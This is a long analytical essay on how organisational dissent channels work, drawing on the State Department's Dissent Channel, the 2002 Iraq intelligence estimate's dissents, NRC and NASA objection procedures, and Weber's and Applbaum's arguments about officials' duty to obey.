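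A diplomat with a pension to protect may not meet the first condition, and a junior officer whom the department can easily replace may not meet the second. If they stay quiet, that is another reason to doubt Alfred Atherton's suggestion that falling use of the Dissent Channel might be a sign of success.

In the exit and voice model, the citizen makes a demand but tells the government nothing it didn't know. A dissent message, however, may contain a fact or an argument that is new to its reader. A Secretary of State who wants the same result as the dissenter has a reason to use that information even if the dissenter makes no threat, as Cyrus Vance seems to have done when junior officers persuaded him about Cambodia. The model therefore fits best when the decision-maker's interests differ from the dissenter's.

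### How reluctant staff can discipline a leader

Staff may also influence a principal without threatening to leave. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) model an organisation with a decision-maker, who has information and chooses a project, and an implementer, who carries it out and may not have that information. Each has their own preferences between the projects. In the paper, "dissent" means a difference between those preferences, so an implementer can dissent without writing a memo.

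Suppose a minister must choose between plan A and plan B. Success with B is worth 10 to her, but success with A is worth 14 because she has private reasons to like it. She has seen evidence about which plan suits the circumstances, and her staff have not. The better-suited plan has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the other has a 60 per cent chance.

If her staff work equally hard on either plan, she always picks A. Even when the evidence favours B, A's 60 per cent chance of 14 is worth 8.4 to her, while B's 80 per cent chance of 10 is worth only 8. Suppose instead that the staff dislike A and put less effort into it, which lowers its chance of success by ten percentage points. When the evidence favours B, A is now worth only 7 to her, so she picks B. When the evidence favours A, she still picks A. If the evidence favours each plan half the time, the overall success rate rises from 70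 to 75 per cent.

The minister's choice of A also becomes more convincing. When her staff were willing to carry out any plan, they could learn nothing from her choice. Now they know that she would not have imposed an unpopular plan without good evidence, which may persuade them to work harder on it.

Disagreement also has a downside in this model, because reluctant staff do worse work even when the leader is right. If their reluctance lowered plan A's chances by 20 points instead of 10, the overall success rate would fall back to 70 per cent and the organisation would gain nothing from the disagreement. The paper's title refers to an optimum because disagreement helps only up to a point, beyond which it does harm.

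The leader in the model listens because unwilling people might do the job badly. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in an earlier version of the paper, called this "passive resistance". Recorded objections may not give the leader this reason to listen, because a State Department dissenter is supposed to object and then implement the policy dutifully. A leader who fully believes in that promise can safely ignore the objection. In practice, few people work as hard on a policy they think is wrong. The leader can therefore learn from a memo that the staff's support is weaker than it looks, even if its author did not intend to convey this.

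A formal veto is more open than foot-dragging. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar also modelled a trading floor where a trader selects an asset and a risk manager decides whether to approve it. Even a veto does not guarantee a good decision, so they examined when this arrangement fails.

### Does the objector have to mean it?

These models treat an objection as a signal or a source of trouble, but it can also affect how listeners think. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied this by comparing sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate.

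Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), adapted from one of Nemeth's books, describes a mock jury that had to agree on an amount of compensation. After the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. Another member, B, either agreed with them or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the other members' arguments, and B's were the same whichever of these the participants believed. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers sorted these into the participants' own ideas and paraphrases of what others had said.

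*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier result in which an assigned critic mostly led people to think of more support for what they already believed, an effect it calls "cognitive bolstering". An organisation that appoints a devil's advocate to make people question a plan could therefore leave them more attached to it.

One possible explanation was that participants in the first experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth and her colleagues addressed this in the second experiment by using three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first believed the assigned position and that the second did not, but they were not told what the third believed. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three devil's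 advocates.

The first of these comparisons matters most for official dissent. Its devil's advocate sincerely held the dissenting view, and everybody knew it, but still prompted less good thinking than a dissenter without an assigned role. Being asked to object seems to weaken an objection even when the objector means it. If this also holds outside the laboratory, President Johnson's label for Ball could have weakened Ball's arguments even among colleagues who never doubted his sincerity.

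In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a single person who challenges a unanimous majority can free others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong. If so, the worked example understates the value of a sincere objection, because it counts only the objector's accuracy and not any better ideas that others have in response.

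Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers, whom they put into groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop people from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. It seems to have worked partly by making them less confident.

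Devil's advocates may still be useful. Roberto (2012), a management scholar, reports an experiment run with two colleagues in which groups had to solve a mystery. In some groups, the researchers told one member to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. These groups did much better than groups with no devil's advocate.

Roberto's result is compatible with Nemeth's because he compared groups with a devil's advocate to groups without one, while she compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. The tasks also differed. Roberto used a hidden-profile mystery, in which each member holds some of the clues and the group has to put them together. Someone who keeps asking questions can bring out the missing clues without believing in any particular answer. But an appointed critic probably can't replace an official who thinks a policy is wrong and has reasons that nobody else has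 considered.

This is good news for dissent channels, since their users volunteer, but it doesn't show that a principal will act on what they write. The experiments measured thoughts, searches and solutions in small groups, and most participants had little to lose by changing their minds.

### The intelligence estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a secret National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Such an estimate gives the agencies' joint view, but any agency that disagrees on a major point can have its dissent included, so the procedure works much like a dissent channel for whole agencies. Congress was about to vote on whether to authorise war, so recorded objections had an unusually good chance of influencing a large decision.

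The declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) include several dissents. Most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and treated its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as compelling evidence. The Energy Department's technical experts thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and thought the tubes were far more likely meant for artillery rockets, partly because the Iraqis wanted so many and made little effort to hide the purchases. The bureau saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme. The Air Force's intelligence director disputed the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

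The dissenters were right about the tubes. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that after the invasion American inspectors found that Iraq had used the tubes only for artillery shells and that its nuclear programme had been dormant for more than a decade.

Few legislators read the whole estimate, which ran to more than 90 pages. Jackson's FactCheck.org article, *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, cites a 2004 Washington Post report that no more than six senators and a handful of House members read past the five-page summary. In a 2007 survey, 22 senators who had served at the time claimed to have read it all. Jackson suspects this number is too high, because by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read it.

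The lack of readers probably matters less than people often suppose. If the summary was the document later released as the key judgments, it contained the disagreements over the tubes, the nuclear programme and the drones. Readers who stopped there would still have known that agencies disagreed about the nuclear evidence, though they would have missed some useful details, such as the State Department bureau's view, on page 84, that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious".

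The public had less information. About a week before the vote, the CIA released an unclassified white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared it with the secret estimate. They found that the white paper omitted "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings, presenting opinions as facts. The secret estimate named the agencies that disagreed, while the public version used phrases such as "most analysts assess" and mentioned only once why the others disagreed.

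Removing the names did damage because a reader who sees "most analysts" will probably imagine a few doubters scattered across the agencies and give their view little weight. Those who had doubts about the tubes included the government's own technical experts on the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that a Senate committee made the same complaint about the drones. The white paper left out the Air Force's dissent, so readers could not know that the agency with primary responsibility for analysing the technology had disagreed. Representative Otis Pike had objected to Kissinger's composite memorandum in 1975 for much the same reason.

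It is less clear that someone set out to hide the dissents. Intelligence officials told the committee they had removed "we" for stylistic reasons, because they expected the white paper to represent the whole government. The committee's vice chairman said the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous, but Mathews and Miller found a few omissions that did the opposite. For example, the white paper left out a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons. However, someone added "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to a sentence about how Iraq could deliver biological weapons, and the officials in charge could not say who.

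President Bush apparently did know about the main dissent. Waas reports that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, handed him a one-page summary in early October. In it, most agencies linked the tubes to uranium enrichment, while the State Department's bureau and the Energy Department thought conventional weapons more likely. Within a week, Bush cited the tubes in a speech without mentioning the disagreement. Waas relied on records and unnamed officials, and the White House refused to release the summary. If his account is right, Bush received a brief statement of the objection in time to consider it, and it still had no visible effect.

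### Why the dissents did not change the vote

Part of the explanation is that the dissents addressed only some of the case for war. All the agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. A legislator who thought those weapons justified war could accept everything the dissenters wrote about the tubes and still vote yes. The same dissent should have mattered a great deal to someone who would support a war only to stop a nuclear bomb. So whether an objection matters depends partly on the listener's reasons for the decision.

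The Energy Department also weakened its own objection by rejecting the main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme while still agreeing that it had. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), a presidential commission on the intelligence failures quoted a senior intelligence officer who thought this position "made sense politically but not substantively". An analyst told the commission that the department had not wanted to deny the revival just before a war. If these accounts are right, the record understated how much the experts' findings undermined the majority's case.

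Timing may have mattered more for the president than for Congress. Paul Pillar, then the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued that the administration used intelligence "to justify a decision already made". Carnegie Endowment (2006) relays his observation that Congress, not the White House, had asked for the estimate. National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (2008) adds that officials had drafted the white paper before anyone requested the estimate. A dissent about tubes is unlikely to sway someone who is already nearly certain or who thinks turning back would be very damaging.

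Later events support Pillar's view. About two weeks before the invasion, the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported to the Security Council on its inspections in Iraq. By then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, inspectors had discredited the estimate's main nuclear claims. The dissenters' case was much stronger than it had been in October, but the United States still invaded.

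Congress was a different kind of audience because it had not yet voted. The House approved the war resolution by 296 to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the full estimate, urged colleagues to do the same and voted no. He later said that its dissents and qualifications led to his decision. This is a clear, though self-reported, example of recorded objections affecting how someone voted. Jackson doubts that many others would have voted no if they had read the estimate, because its majority view was still alarming.

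The printed dissents later helped defend the people who had produced the estimate. In July 2004 John McLaughlin, the acting director of central intelligence, accepted that the key judgments lacked adequate qualifications. But he argued that anyone who read the whole document would have found "ample material for serious debate". He was right about the secret text, but the public had only the white paper and could not have had that debate.

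### Signs that a channel has become a ritual

An outsider can seldom tell from one rejected objection whether anybody considered it. A long series is more informative. Suppose that an honest principal would accept one in five decision-relevant objections. The chance of five rejections in a row is then about one in three, but the chance of 20 in a row is only about 1 per cent. The State Department's messages are too secret for outsiders to count in this way, and nobody knows what the right acceptance rate would be. Other signs are easier to observe, although an honest channel may show one or two of them:

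- Objections usually reach the principal after the organisation has announced the decision, signed the contracts or moved the troops, and nobody considers any change smaller than cancellation.
- Leaders choose who will object, or expect the same person to object every time. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, warns that devil's advocacy becomes "a mere formality" when the advocate doesn't mean it.
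- Replies would fit almost any objection on the subject. A reply that answers the strongest argument, or explains what evidence would have changed the decision, is much harder to write without having thought about it.
- The people who summarise an objection for others leave out its reasons, or the expertise of whoever made it.
- Leaders can tell an audience how many views they heard, but can't name a decision, deadline or safeguard that they changed because of one.
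- People whose cooperation the principal needs take their disagreements elsewhere, and leave the official channel to staff whom the principal can safely ignore.

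## Do channels that must rule on the dispute do better?

Joseph Cassidy does not recall any formal answer to his dissent message on Iraq. An engineer who objects at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should fare better, because the agency must investigate formal objections and rule on them in writing. The NRC created this procedure in 1980, a year after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant. It has been unusually open about the results, so its records are the best place to check whether requiring a ruling makes objections more effective.

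### Before the decision and after it

The NRC has two dissent procedures. The Non-Concurrence Process, added in 2006, is for staff who help prepare or review a draft document. An inspection report, for example, goes to several people for approval before a manager signs it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that follows nuclear safety, explains in its blog post *Chillin’ at the NRC* that a reviewer who disagrees can record a non-concurrence beside their name and fill in a form. The agency must then respond in writing.

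The NRC (2020) later gave the final decision on these objections to a senior manager ranked above the document's signer. Managers normally wait for the evaluation before they sign, but the rules let them sign early for a "compelling reason". Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review of both procedures, recommended requiring managers to consult the head of the office that runs the procedures before signing early. The objection can also accompany the document. In one NRC paper on reactor inspections, staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence while preparing the paper.

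Someone who is unhappy with the response, or who had no part in the draft, can file a Differing Professional Opinion once the agency has settled its position. According to POGO, an employee or contractor emails a technical, legal or policy objection and must show that they tried to settle the matter informally or explain why they didn't. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can ask a surrogate to deal with the panel.

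A programme manager then sets up a panel of at least three people, where possible with relevant expertise and from outside the chains of command of everyone involved. The objector can suggest candidates, one of whom should be on the panel. Everyone involved signs a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one the objector asked. The panel reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report.

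The panel only advises. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, rules on the dispute and has to give reasons. Under the NRC's (2023) rules, this manager also assigns any follow-up work and sets deadlines for it. An employee who loses can appeal to the executive director for operations, a senior career official whose decision is final, but a contractor cannot. The objector can also ask the agency to publish the file, with or without their name, though managers decide what to release.

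This is much more than the State Department offers, but the person who rules is a manager at the agency whose decision is in dispute, not an independent judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* also points out that the objector's nominee can never form a majority on a panel of three or more. Objectors who lose must still perform the tasks that follow from the ruling, "even if they disagree", so in this respect they are in the same position as diplomats.

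### How often does a ruling change anything?

The NRC does not seem to have recorded what share of objections changed a decision, which would be the most useful statistic. In 2018 Harrison recommended that the agency start tracking which objections "made a positive difference". The existing records confirmed complaints about delay but contained no data on the other problems staff had raised.

The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) comes closest to an answer. A panel of managers and a union representative read all 47 files accumulated since 1994. Eight were formal opinions and 39 were "views", an earlier stage that the panel recommended abolishing. The panel also had to find objectors who deserved recognition. It began with 16 candidates, dropped three whose objections were not significant enough, and found that six already had adequate recognition. It recommended letters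 of commendation for five of the remaining seven and awards for the other two, whose objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions".

Two out of 47, or about 4 per cent, is a minimum, because some of the six people with earlier recognition may also have changed decisions. If all 13 of the objections that the panel thought worth recognising did so, the share would be 28 per cent. The true figure for important changes was probably between the two. Even a share of 4 per cent would not mean that the procedure was failing, since nobody knows how many of the 47 objections were right.

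For the next decade, the published figures show how many objections the agency ruled on, but not how many of those rulings favoured the objector. In 2014 the NRC reported that staff had filed 28 Differing Professional Opinions since 2004. One objector had withdrawn, and the agency had ruled on 24 of the other 27.

The clearest individual success came in 2019, after an employee objected to how the agency handled a question about reactor fuel. A manager rejected the objection, and the employee appealed. The executive director for operations replied that the agency had made or would make "several important changes" to its processes as a result, and commended the employee. According to POGO, such changes and clarifications are not uncommon.

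Staff also use these procedures more than diplomats use theirs. From 2010 to 2018 the NRC received an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three Differing Professional Opinions a year. That is about twice the State Department's long-run average, though the NRC is a much smaller agency. One reason may be that a non-concurrence is part of the routine process for approving a document, which makes it a less dramatic step than writing to the Secretary of State.

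Some of the agency's managers seem to value the procedures for reasons other than their results. Harrison found broad agreement among the people he interviewed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That closely matches what a critic would call a safety valve. But the same review treated it as a serious failure if an objection that should change a decision did not. The managers apparently wanted both a hearing for staff and better decisions, but had not measured how often objections improved decisions.

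### A reactor with a damaged generator

A 2017 dispute shows the strengths and limits of the longer procedure. The owner of a nuclear plant with a damaged emergency generator asked the NRC to let the reactor keep running. Emergency generators power a reactor's safety equipment if the plant loses its outside electricity supply. The NRC agreed, and members of its staff then filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approval.

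The panel issued its report on 5 June 2017. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation ruled on 28 June, and the agency published the objections, the report and the ruling together on 21 July. The Union of Concerned Scientists subtitled its post about the case "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", which suggests its author thought the agency had accepted much of the objectors' argument and still ruled against them.

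People outside the agency could therefore read the dispute and criticise the ruling within weeks. Publication lets them see whether the panel answered the objectors' best arguments, although it does not make the ruling correct. They can almost never see this with a dissent message.

However, this procedure begins only after the agency has decided. Permission to run a reactor during repairs is temporary and may expire before a panel finishes its work. The objectors may win a better rule for next time, but they are unlikely to stop the action they objected to. They have a better chance of stopping it if they object to the draft approval through the Non-Concurrence Process.

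Later events would not have shown who was right either. Suppose, for illustration, that running without the generator raised the chance of a serious accident during those weeks from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Most engineers would consider that a terrible decision, but 999 times out of 1,000 there would still be no serious accident. Although nuclear safety is a technical subject, its disputes do not always have answers that anyone can check.

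### What the objectors say

The surveys of people who have used these procedures seem to contradict each other.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Differing Professional Opinion users, published 2014 | 9 of the 12 who still worked at the agency | All 9 said management heard their views; 7 said the process added value to the final decision |
| Non-Concurrence users, 2013 | POGO gives no number | 75% said that using the process had led to a worse performance rating |
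| Differing Professional Opinion users, 2016 | The NRC withheld the number | 100% reported some negative consequence |
| All staff, published 2014 | Agency-wide survey | 15% would be unwilling to file a Differing Professional Opinion |
| All staff, 2015 | Agency-wide survey | 20% did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation |

The groups surveyed were tiny. In the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), officials released a study of reprisals but blacked out figures from a confidential survey of objectors, because so few people had received it that readers might identify them. This was probably the 2016 survey, so "100 per cent" may mean only a handful of people. Percentages can mislead in the other direction too. POGO reports that 89 per cent of objectors in 2013 thought the panel's review was timely. This is almost certainly eight of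 the nine people in the survey the agency published in 2014. Most cases at the time took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120.

The 2014 survey also reached only people still at the agency, so its score excludes anyone who had left in disgust. Six of the nine had received an award, which may have improved their opinion of the process or may show that the agency rewards some of its critics.

But the results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys asked about different things. An engineer can think that a panel was fair and improved the decision, and also find that colleagues have stopped inviting them to meetings. The 2016 survey counted consequences like this, as well as changes to people's responsibilities and lost chances for career development. A panel may therefore judge an objection well but do little to protect the person who raised it.

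Some objectors may blame the process for setbacks it did not cause. In the same study of reprisals, the NRC gave the example of an employee whose training is cancelled for unrelated reasons. It concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive, but that the perception of it might keep people from raising concerns. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the agency was investigating itself.

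Individual accounts suggest that the problem went beyond perception. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who had filed three Differing Professional Opinions, wrote in 2017 that managers had left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the agency's four regions, reported that senior executives had called the filings "nuclear bombs" and complained that managers who submitted them made staff distrust management. Pruett was replying to a ruling on his own objection in June 2017, the same month as the ruling on the generator, and may have been one of the objectors in that case. If a director felt this pressure, a junior engineer probably would too.

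The NRC has tried to address retaliation. In 2019, its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* described plans for a neutral fact-finding process for people who alleged retaliation, and the 2023 rules refer to a policy for handling such allegations. Those rules also tell managers not to hold an objection against the person who raised it in a performance appraisal, though a similar rule at the State Department did not protect Arthur Purcell.

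### Faster rulings

Objectors and managers want different improvements. Harrison sorted more than 400 complaints about the two procedures and found that objectors worried mainly about effectiveness, such as whether the review was objective and they could trust the people involved. The managers who made the rulings worried mainly about efficiency. He called this the project's biggest challenge, since the agency wanted better reviews that took fewer hours.

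Recent changes have mostly addressed the managers' complaint. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, urged the NRC to resolve Differing Professional Opinions faster and find ways to settle them without escalation. Congress had already told the agency in the ADVANCE Act to keep an objection's effect on schedules proportionate to the issue's safety significance. An executive order also called for a more efficient NRC.

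Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC used to take 59 business days to handle a non-concurrence and now aims for 11 to 15. For a Differing Professional Opinion, the target has fallen from 135 business days to between 11 and 21 days. Staff who review an objection will work on nothing else until they finish. The agency will use a screening tool to rank each objection by its importance for safety, and it will not repeat work on issues it has already dealt with.

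Faster rulings could help objectors as well as managers, because fewer would come too late to matter. Reviewers with no other duties may also do a better job in three weeks than distracted ones do in six months. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. But his evidence was two pilot cases, both non-concurrences, that took an average of 7.5 business days. They are weak evidence that a panel can investigate a difficult Differing Professional Opinion in a month.

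Engineers often disagree about how dangerous something is, but the screening tool ranks objections by safety significance before anyone has reviewed the argument. An objector who believes that colleagues have underestimated a risk may get a short review because the agency still underestimates it.

King also said that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, roughly half the earlier rate. Harrison's interviewees agreed that such numbers can fall for good or bad reasons, as they can at the State Department.

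### NASA makes the decision wait

NASA created its Dissenting Opinion process after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. It covers any substantial disagreement with a decision that the dissenter thinks is against the agency's interests. According to POGO, the two sides must write a joint document listing the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The responsible manager then decides, and a dissenter who loses can appeal up the chain of command as far as the head of NASA. At least two have done so.

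NASA's process differs from the NRC's panels mainly in that people can object before a decision is final, and NASA usually puts the decision on hold while they argue. This gives objectors leverage without having to threaten to resign. A manager who wants to proceed with a project has a reason to address the objection quickly and seriously, because ignoring it usually leaves the decision on hold.

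A rule like this could let one stubborn person hold up a launch for months. Nigel Packham, who manages a flight safety office at NASA, said that two cases he helped with took between four and seven months. Managers may therefore go ahead during a dispute, but only if they acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. This exception is clever because a manager who goes ahead has to create a record of who is to blame if something goes wrong.

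Nobody can tell how well this works, because NASA settles disputes at the lowest level it can, keeps no central record of them and doesn't require managers to report them. It has more information about an older system for reporting safety hazards, which it created after the Challenger disaster. Employees mail a report to a contractor, who removes their names before safety officials see it. They had used this system at least 808 times by 2020, or almost 25 times a year. NASA closes a case only when it has finished any corrective work. A narrow, anonymous channel evidently gets more use than an elaborate one with a panel, though reporting a hazard is also a smaller step than challenging a colleague's decision.

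The Energy Department modelled its procedure on the NRC's but limited it to technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. An official who wants to depart from the review panel's recommendation needs approval from someone more senior. This is a useful check on a manager who has already made up their mind, and the same rule would give the NRC's panels more power.

Other parts of the procedure are weaker. The panel needs only one department employee and can sometimes consist of a single person. A manager employed by the contractor whose work is in dispute may make the first decision, although the objector can then appeal to the department's headquarters. Contractors employ more than 95,000 people, while the department itself employs 14,000. POGO found little public information about the department's channel and gives no figures for its results.

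### Is it the procedure or the question?

Technical or factual questions that went through a channel without a ruling can help show whether technical agencies owe their better record to their procedures or their subject matter.

USAID had its own dissent channel, separate from the State Department's, that promised only a reply. In 2013 José Garzón, a USAID foreign service officer, used it to object that the agency employed too few Hispanic people. Donald Steinberg, the deputy administrator at the time, told POGO that the agency examined its hiring standards in response, found that requiring a master's degree screened out a disproportionate number of minority candidates, and changed the standards. Garzón was unimpressed and wrote that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". If Steinberg's account is right, though, the objection succeeded without a panel because the agency could check it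 against personnel data. The State Department's success with road signs in Panama was similar.

The 2019 dispute about reactor fuel suggests the opposite. The first manager rejected the objection, and the changes came only after the employee appealed to someone else. The question was the same at both stages, so the right to a second decision probably led to the changes. Under the State Department's rules, the matter would have ended with the first reply.

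The generator case suggests that engineers may not have much better access to the truth than diplomats, at least about rare accidents. But they agree more on how to argue. A panel can ask whether colleagues followed the agency's own rules, used an accepted method or left out a known risk. A diplomat who thinks the embassy has backed the wrong faction has no rulebook for choosing one. This shared way of judging arguments may matter more than having answers that anyone can check.

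The NRC's records could provide better evidence, because its procedures accept objections about law, policy and administration as well as engineering, and it publishes summaries of many rulings. Researchers could compare how often each kind of objection succeeds under the same rules. If policy objections did about as well as technical ones, that would suggest the procedure explains more of their success.

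### Could an agency rule on political disputes?

Most political decisions depend partly on facts, and a panel could rule on those facts. In 2002, for example, a group of centrifuge engineers could have judged whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were suitable for enriching uranium. If they had ruled in favour of the Energy Department's experts, a president would have found the ruling much harder to leave out of a speech than a dissent.

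A panel can also be wrong, and its ruling then makes the error official. A panel drawn from the agencies that all misjudged Iraq's chemical and biological weapons would presumably have been wrong too. Anyone who doubted that those weapons existed would have been worse off after losing than if nobody had ruled. The NRC's policy of not repeating reviews saves time when the first ruling was right, but it makes a mistaken ruling harder to reopen.

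A channel that must rule on a dispute could therefore give a leader better cover than one that only records objections. A leader with an unanswered memo on file has to explain why its author was wrong, while one who has won a ruling can point out that a panel of experts reviewed the dispute and that the objector had a chance to appeal.

Other parts of a political dispute are about priorities. A panel might have told Henry Kissinger whether Turkey was likely to invade Cyprus, but not how much risk of war was worth accepting to keep the Greek government friendly. Elected leaders and their appointees have the authority to make that choice, and few voters would want three civil servants to make it for them.

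Before the invasion of Iraq, Britain had something like a binding ruling in the Attorney General's opinion on whether the war would be legal. But the duty to rule did little good without an early deadline and more independence from the people who wanted a particular answer.

The State Department could still borrow several practices from the technical agencies without asking anyone to rule on foreign policy. It could let dissenters nominate one of the people who review their message, get them to agree on a summary of the dispute before anyone replies, and allow an appeal to an official who had no part in the policy. It could also follow NASA in requiring a leader who goes ahead during a dispute to accept responsibility for the risk in writing. Diplomats and their superiors could do this even when they disagree about what would count as a right answer.

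## Is containing dissent a fault?

Elected leaders, and the people they appoint, are entitled to make decisions their staff dislike. If diplomats could stop a policy just by objecting to it, these unelected officials would have more say over it than the voters who chose a president for promising it. Critics of dissent channels tend to count every overruled objection as a small defeat for good government, but according to this democratic defence, a channel in which staff usually lose may be working as it should.

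A channel can contain dissent by keeping dissenters from overriding the principal or by keeping the public from learning that they disagreed. The democratic defence supports the first much better than the second. It also applies better to governments than to companies, because the public doesn't elect chief executives.

### The duty to carry out a decision

*Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919), a lecture that the German sociologist Max Weber gave to students in Munich, contains a famous account of the civil servant's duty. Weber thought politicians and civil servants had opposite codes of honour. Politicians fight for a cause and take personal responsibility for what they do, while civil servants administer without taking sides. A civil servant may protest against an order that seems wrong, but if the superior insists, the civil servant should carry it out as conscientiously as if they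 agreed with it. Otherwise, Weber warned, "the whole apparatus would fall to pieces".

This is close to what the State Department now asks of its dissenters. Weber saw such obedience as moral discipline, not weakness.

But Weber also held that a leader is personally responsible for a decision and must not "reject or transfer" that responsibility. A leader who answers criticism by pointing out that every department had its say is trying to transfer some of that responsibility. Weber's argument for obedience therefore doesn't apply to leaders who use recorded objections to avoid answering for the results.

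Laurence Silberman, a former American judge and ambassador, held a strict version of this view. As the Civitas Institute quotes him, civil servants who have already objected through the proper channels have only two options, "to resign publicly or to soldier on". That rules out refusing an order while staying in the job, as well as resisting in secret.

Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, asks whether officials may use their discretion to pursue policies that their superiors, the legislature and most citizens do not support. He argues that officials have a duty to obey, but a limited one. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000), he argues that a job cannot ordinarily make it right to do what would otherwise be wrong. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who kept his post through the Revolution and executed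 the king, then the members of each defeated faction, with the same professional detachment. Sanson served every regime as if he agreed with it, which is roughly what Weber asked of a civil servant.

Applbaum concludes that public servants must judge both whether a policy is just and whether it is legitimate, and that their judgement will sometimes justify disobedience. This doesn't entitle them to resist every policy they would have voted against. In a later article, *Legitimacy Revisited* (2024), Applbaum accepts that legitimate rule ordinarily supports a duty to obey, though he leaves room for justified civil disobedience.

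*Ethics for Adversaries* also helps to show what the democratic defence has to prove. People who set aside their own moral judgement at work often appeal to a division of labour. In government, leaders choose policy, officials carry it out and voters punish leaders who choose badly, so the system as a whole is supposed to weigh what no single official does. Applbaum thinks anyone who argues this way must show that the mechanism works. Even if it does, the system does not automatically justify everything it asks of the people in it. A secret dissent channel makes it hard to show that the mechanism works, because voters can't easily punish a leader for ignoring a warning they have never heard of.

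### What staff might do instead

How good a dissent channel looks depends on what its users would do without it. Rosemary O'Leary, a professor of public administration at the University of Kansas, has spent much of her career studying public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret. She calls this guerrilla government. She first encountered it as a manager at a state environmental agency, when her boss told her to fire her most creative employee, who had been leaking data and working secretly with environmental groups.

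The central thesis of O'Leary's book on the subject, *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), is that most cases reflect "inevitable tensions between bureaucracy and democracy" (quoted in *Internal Warfare*, 陳's 2006 review for a Taiwanese journal). The methods she describes are often undramatic, such as stalling, letting a superior's mistake go uncorrected, or ghost-writing letters for a friendly pressure group. Four scientists in Nevada, three of them federal employees, secretly promoted a bill to secure water for the state's wetlands. Congress passed it even though their superiors had testified against it.

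Stalling works equally well whatever an official's cause, but most people's opinion of such methods probably depends on the cause. O'Leary's cases include Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania who secretly signed thousands of visas for Jewish refugees during the Second World War. She also mentions police officers who follow their own ideas about crime control instead of their department's. Shinar (2013) argues in *Dissenting from Within* that resistance by officials can start public debate and lead to fairer results, but his examples include the Southern officials who resisted *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against racial segregation in schools.

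The main ways of responding to a disputed policy differ in who learns about the disagreement and who ends up deciding.

| Response | Does the leader hear the reasons? | Does the public? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No | No | The leader |
| Confidential dissent message | Yes, if it gets through | Often not for decades | The leader |
| Leak | Perhaps, from the press | Yes, or the part the leaker chose | The leader, under pressure |
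| Slow-walking | No | No | Partly the official |
| Open refusal | Yes | Often | The leader, who has to find someone else |

Slow-walking a policy does badly by democratic standards. If a policy fails because staff sabotaged it, the leader and the voters may both conclude that it was a bad idea. Staff reluctance can restrain a leader who knows about it, but a leader can't respond to secret resistance. A dissent message at least leaves the decision with the person who is accountable for it.

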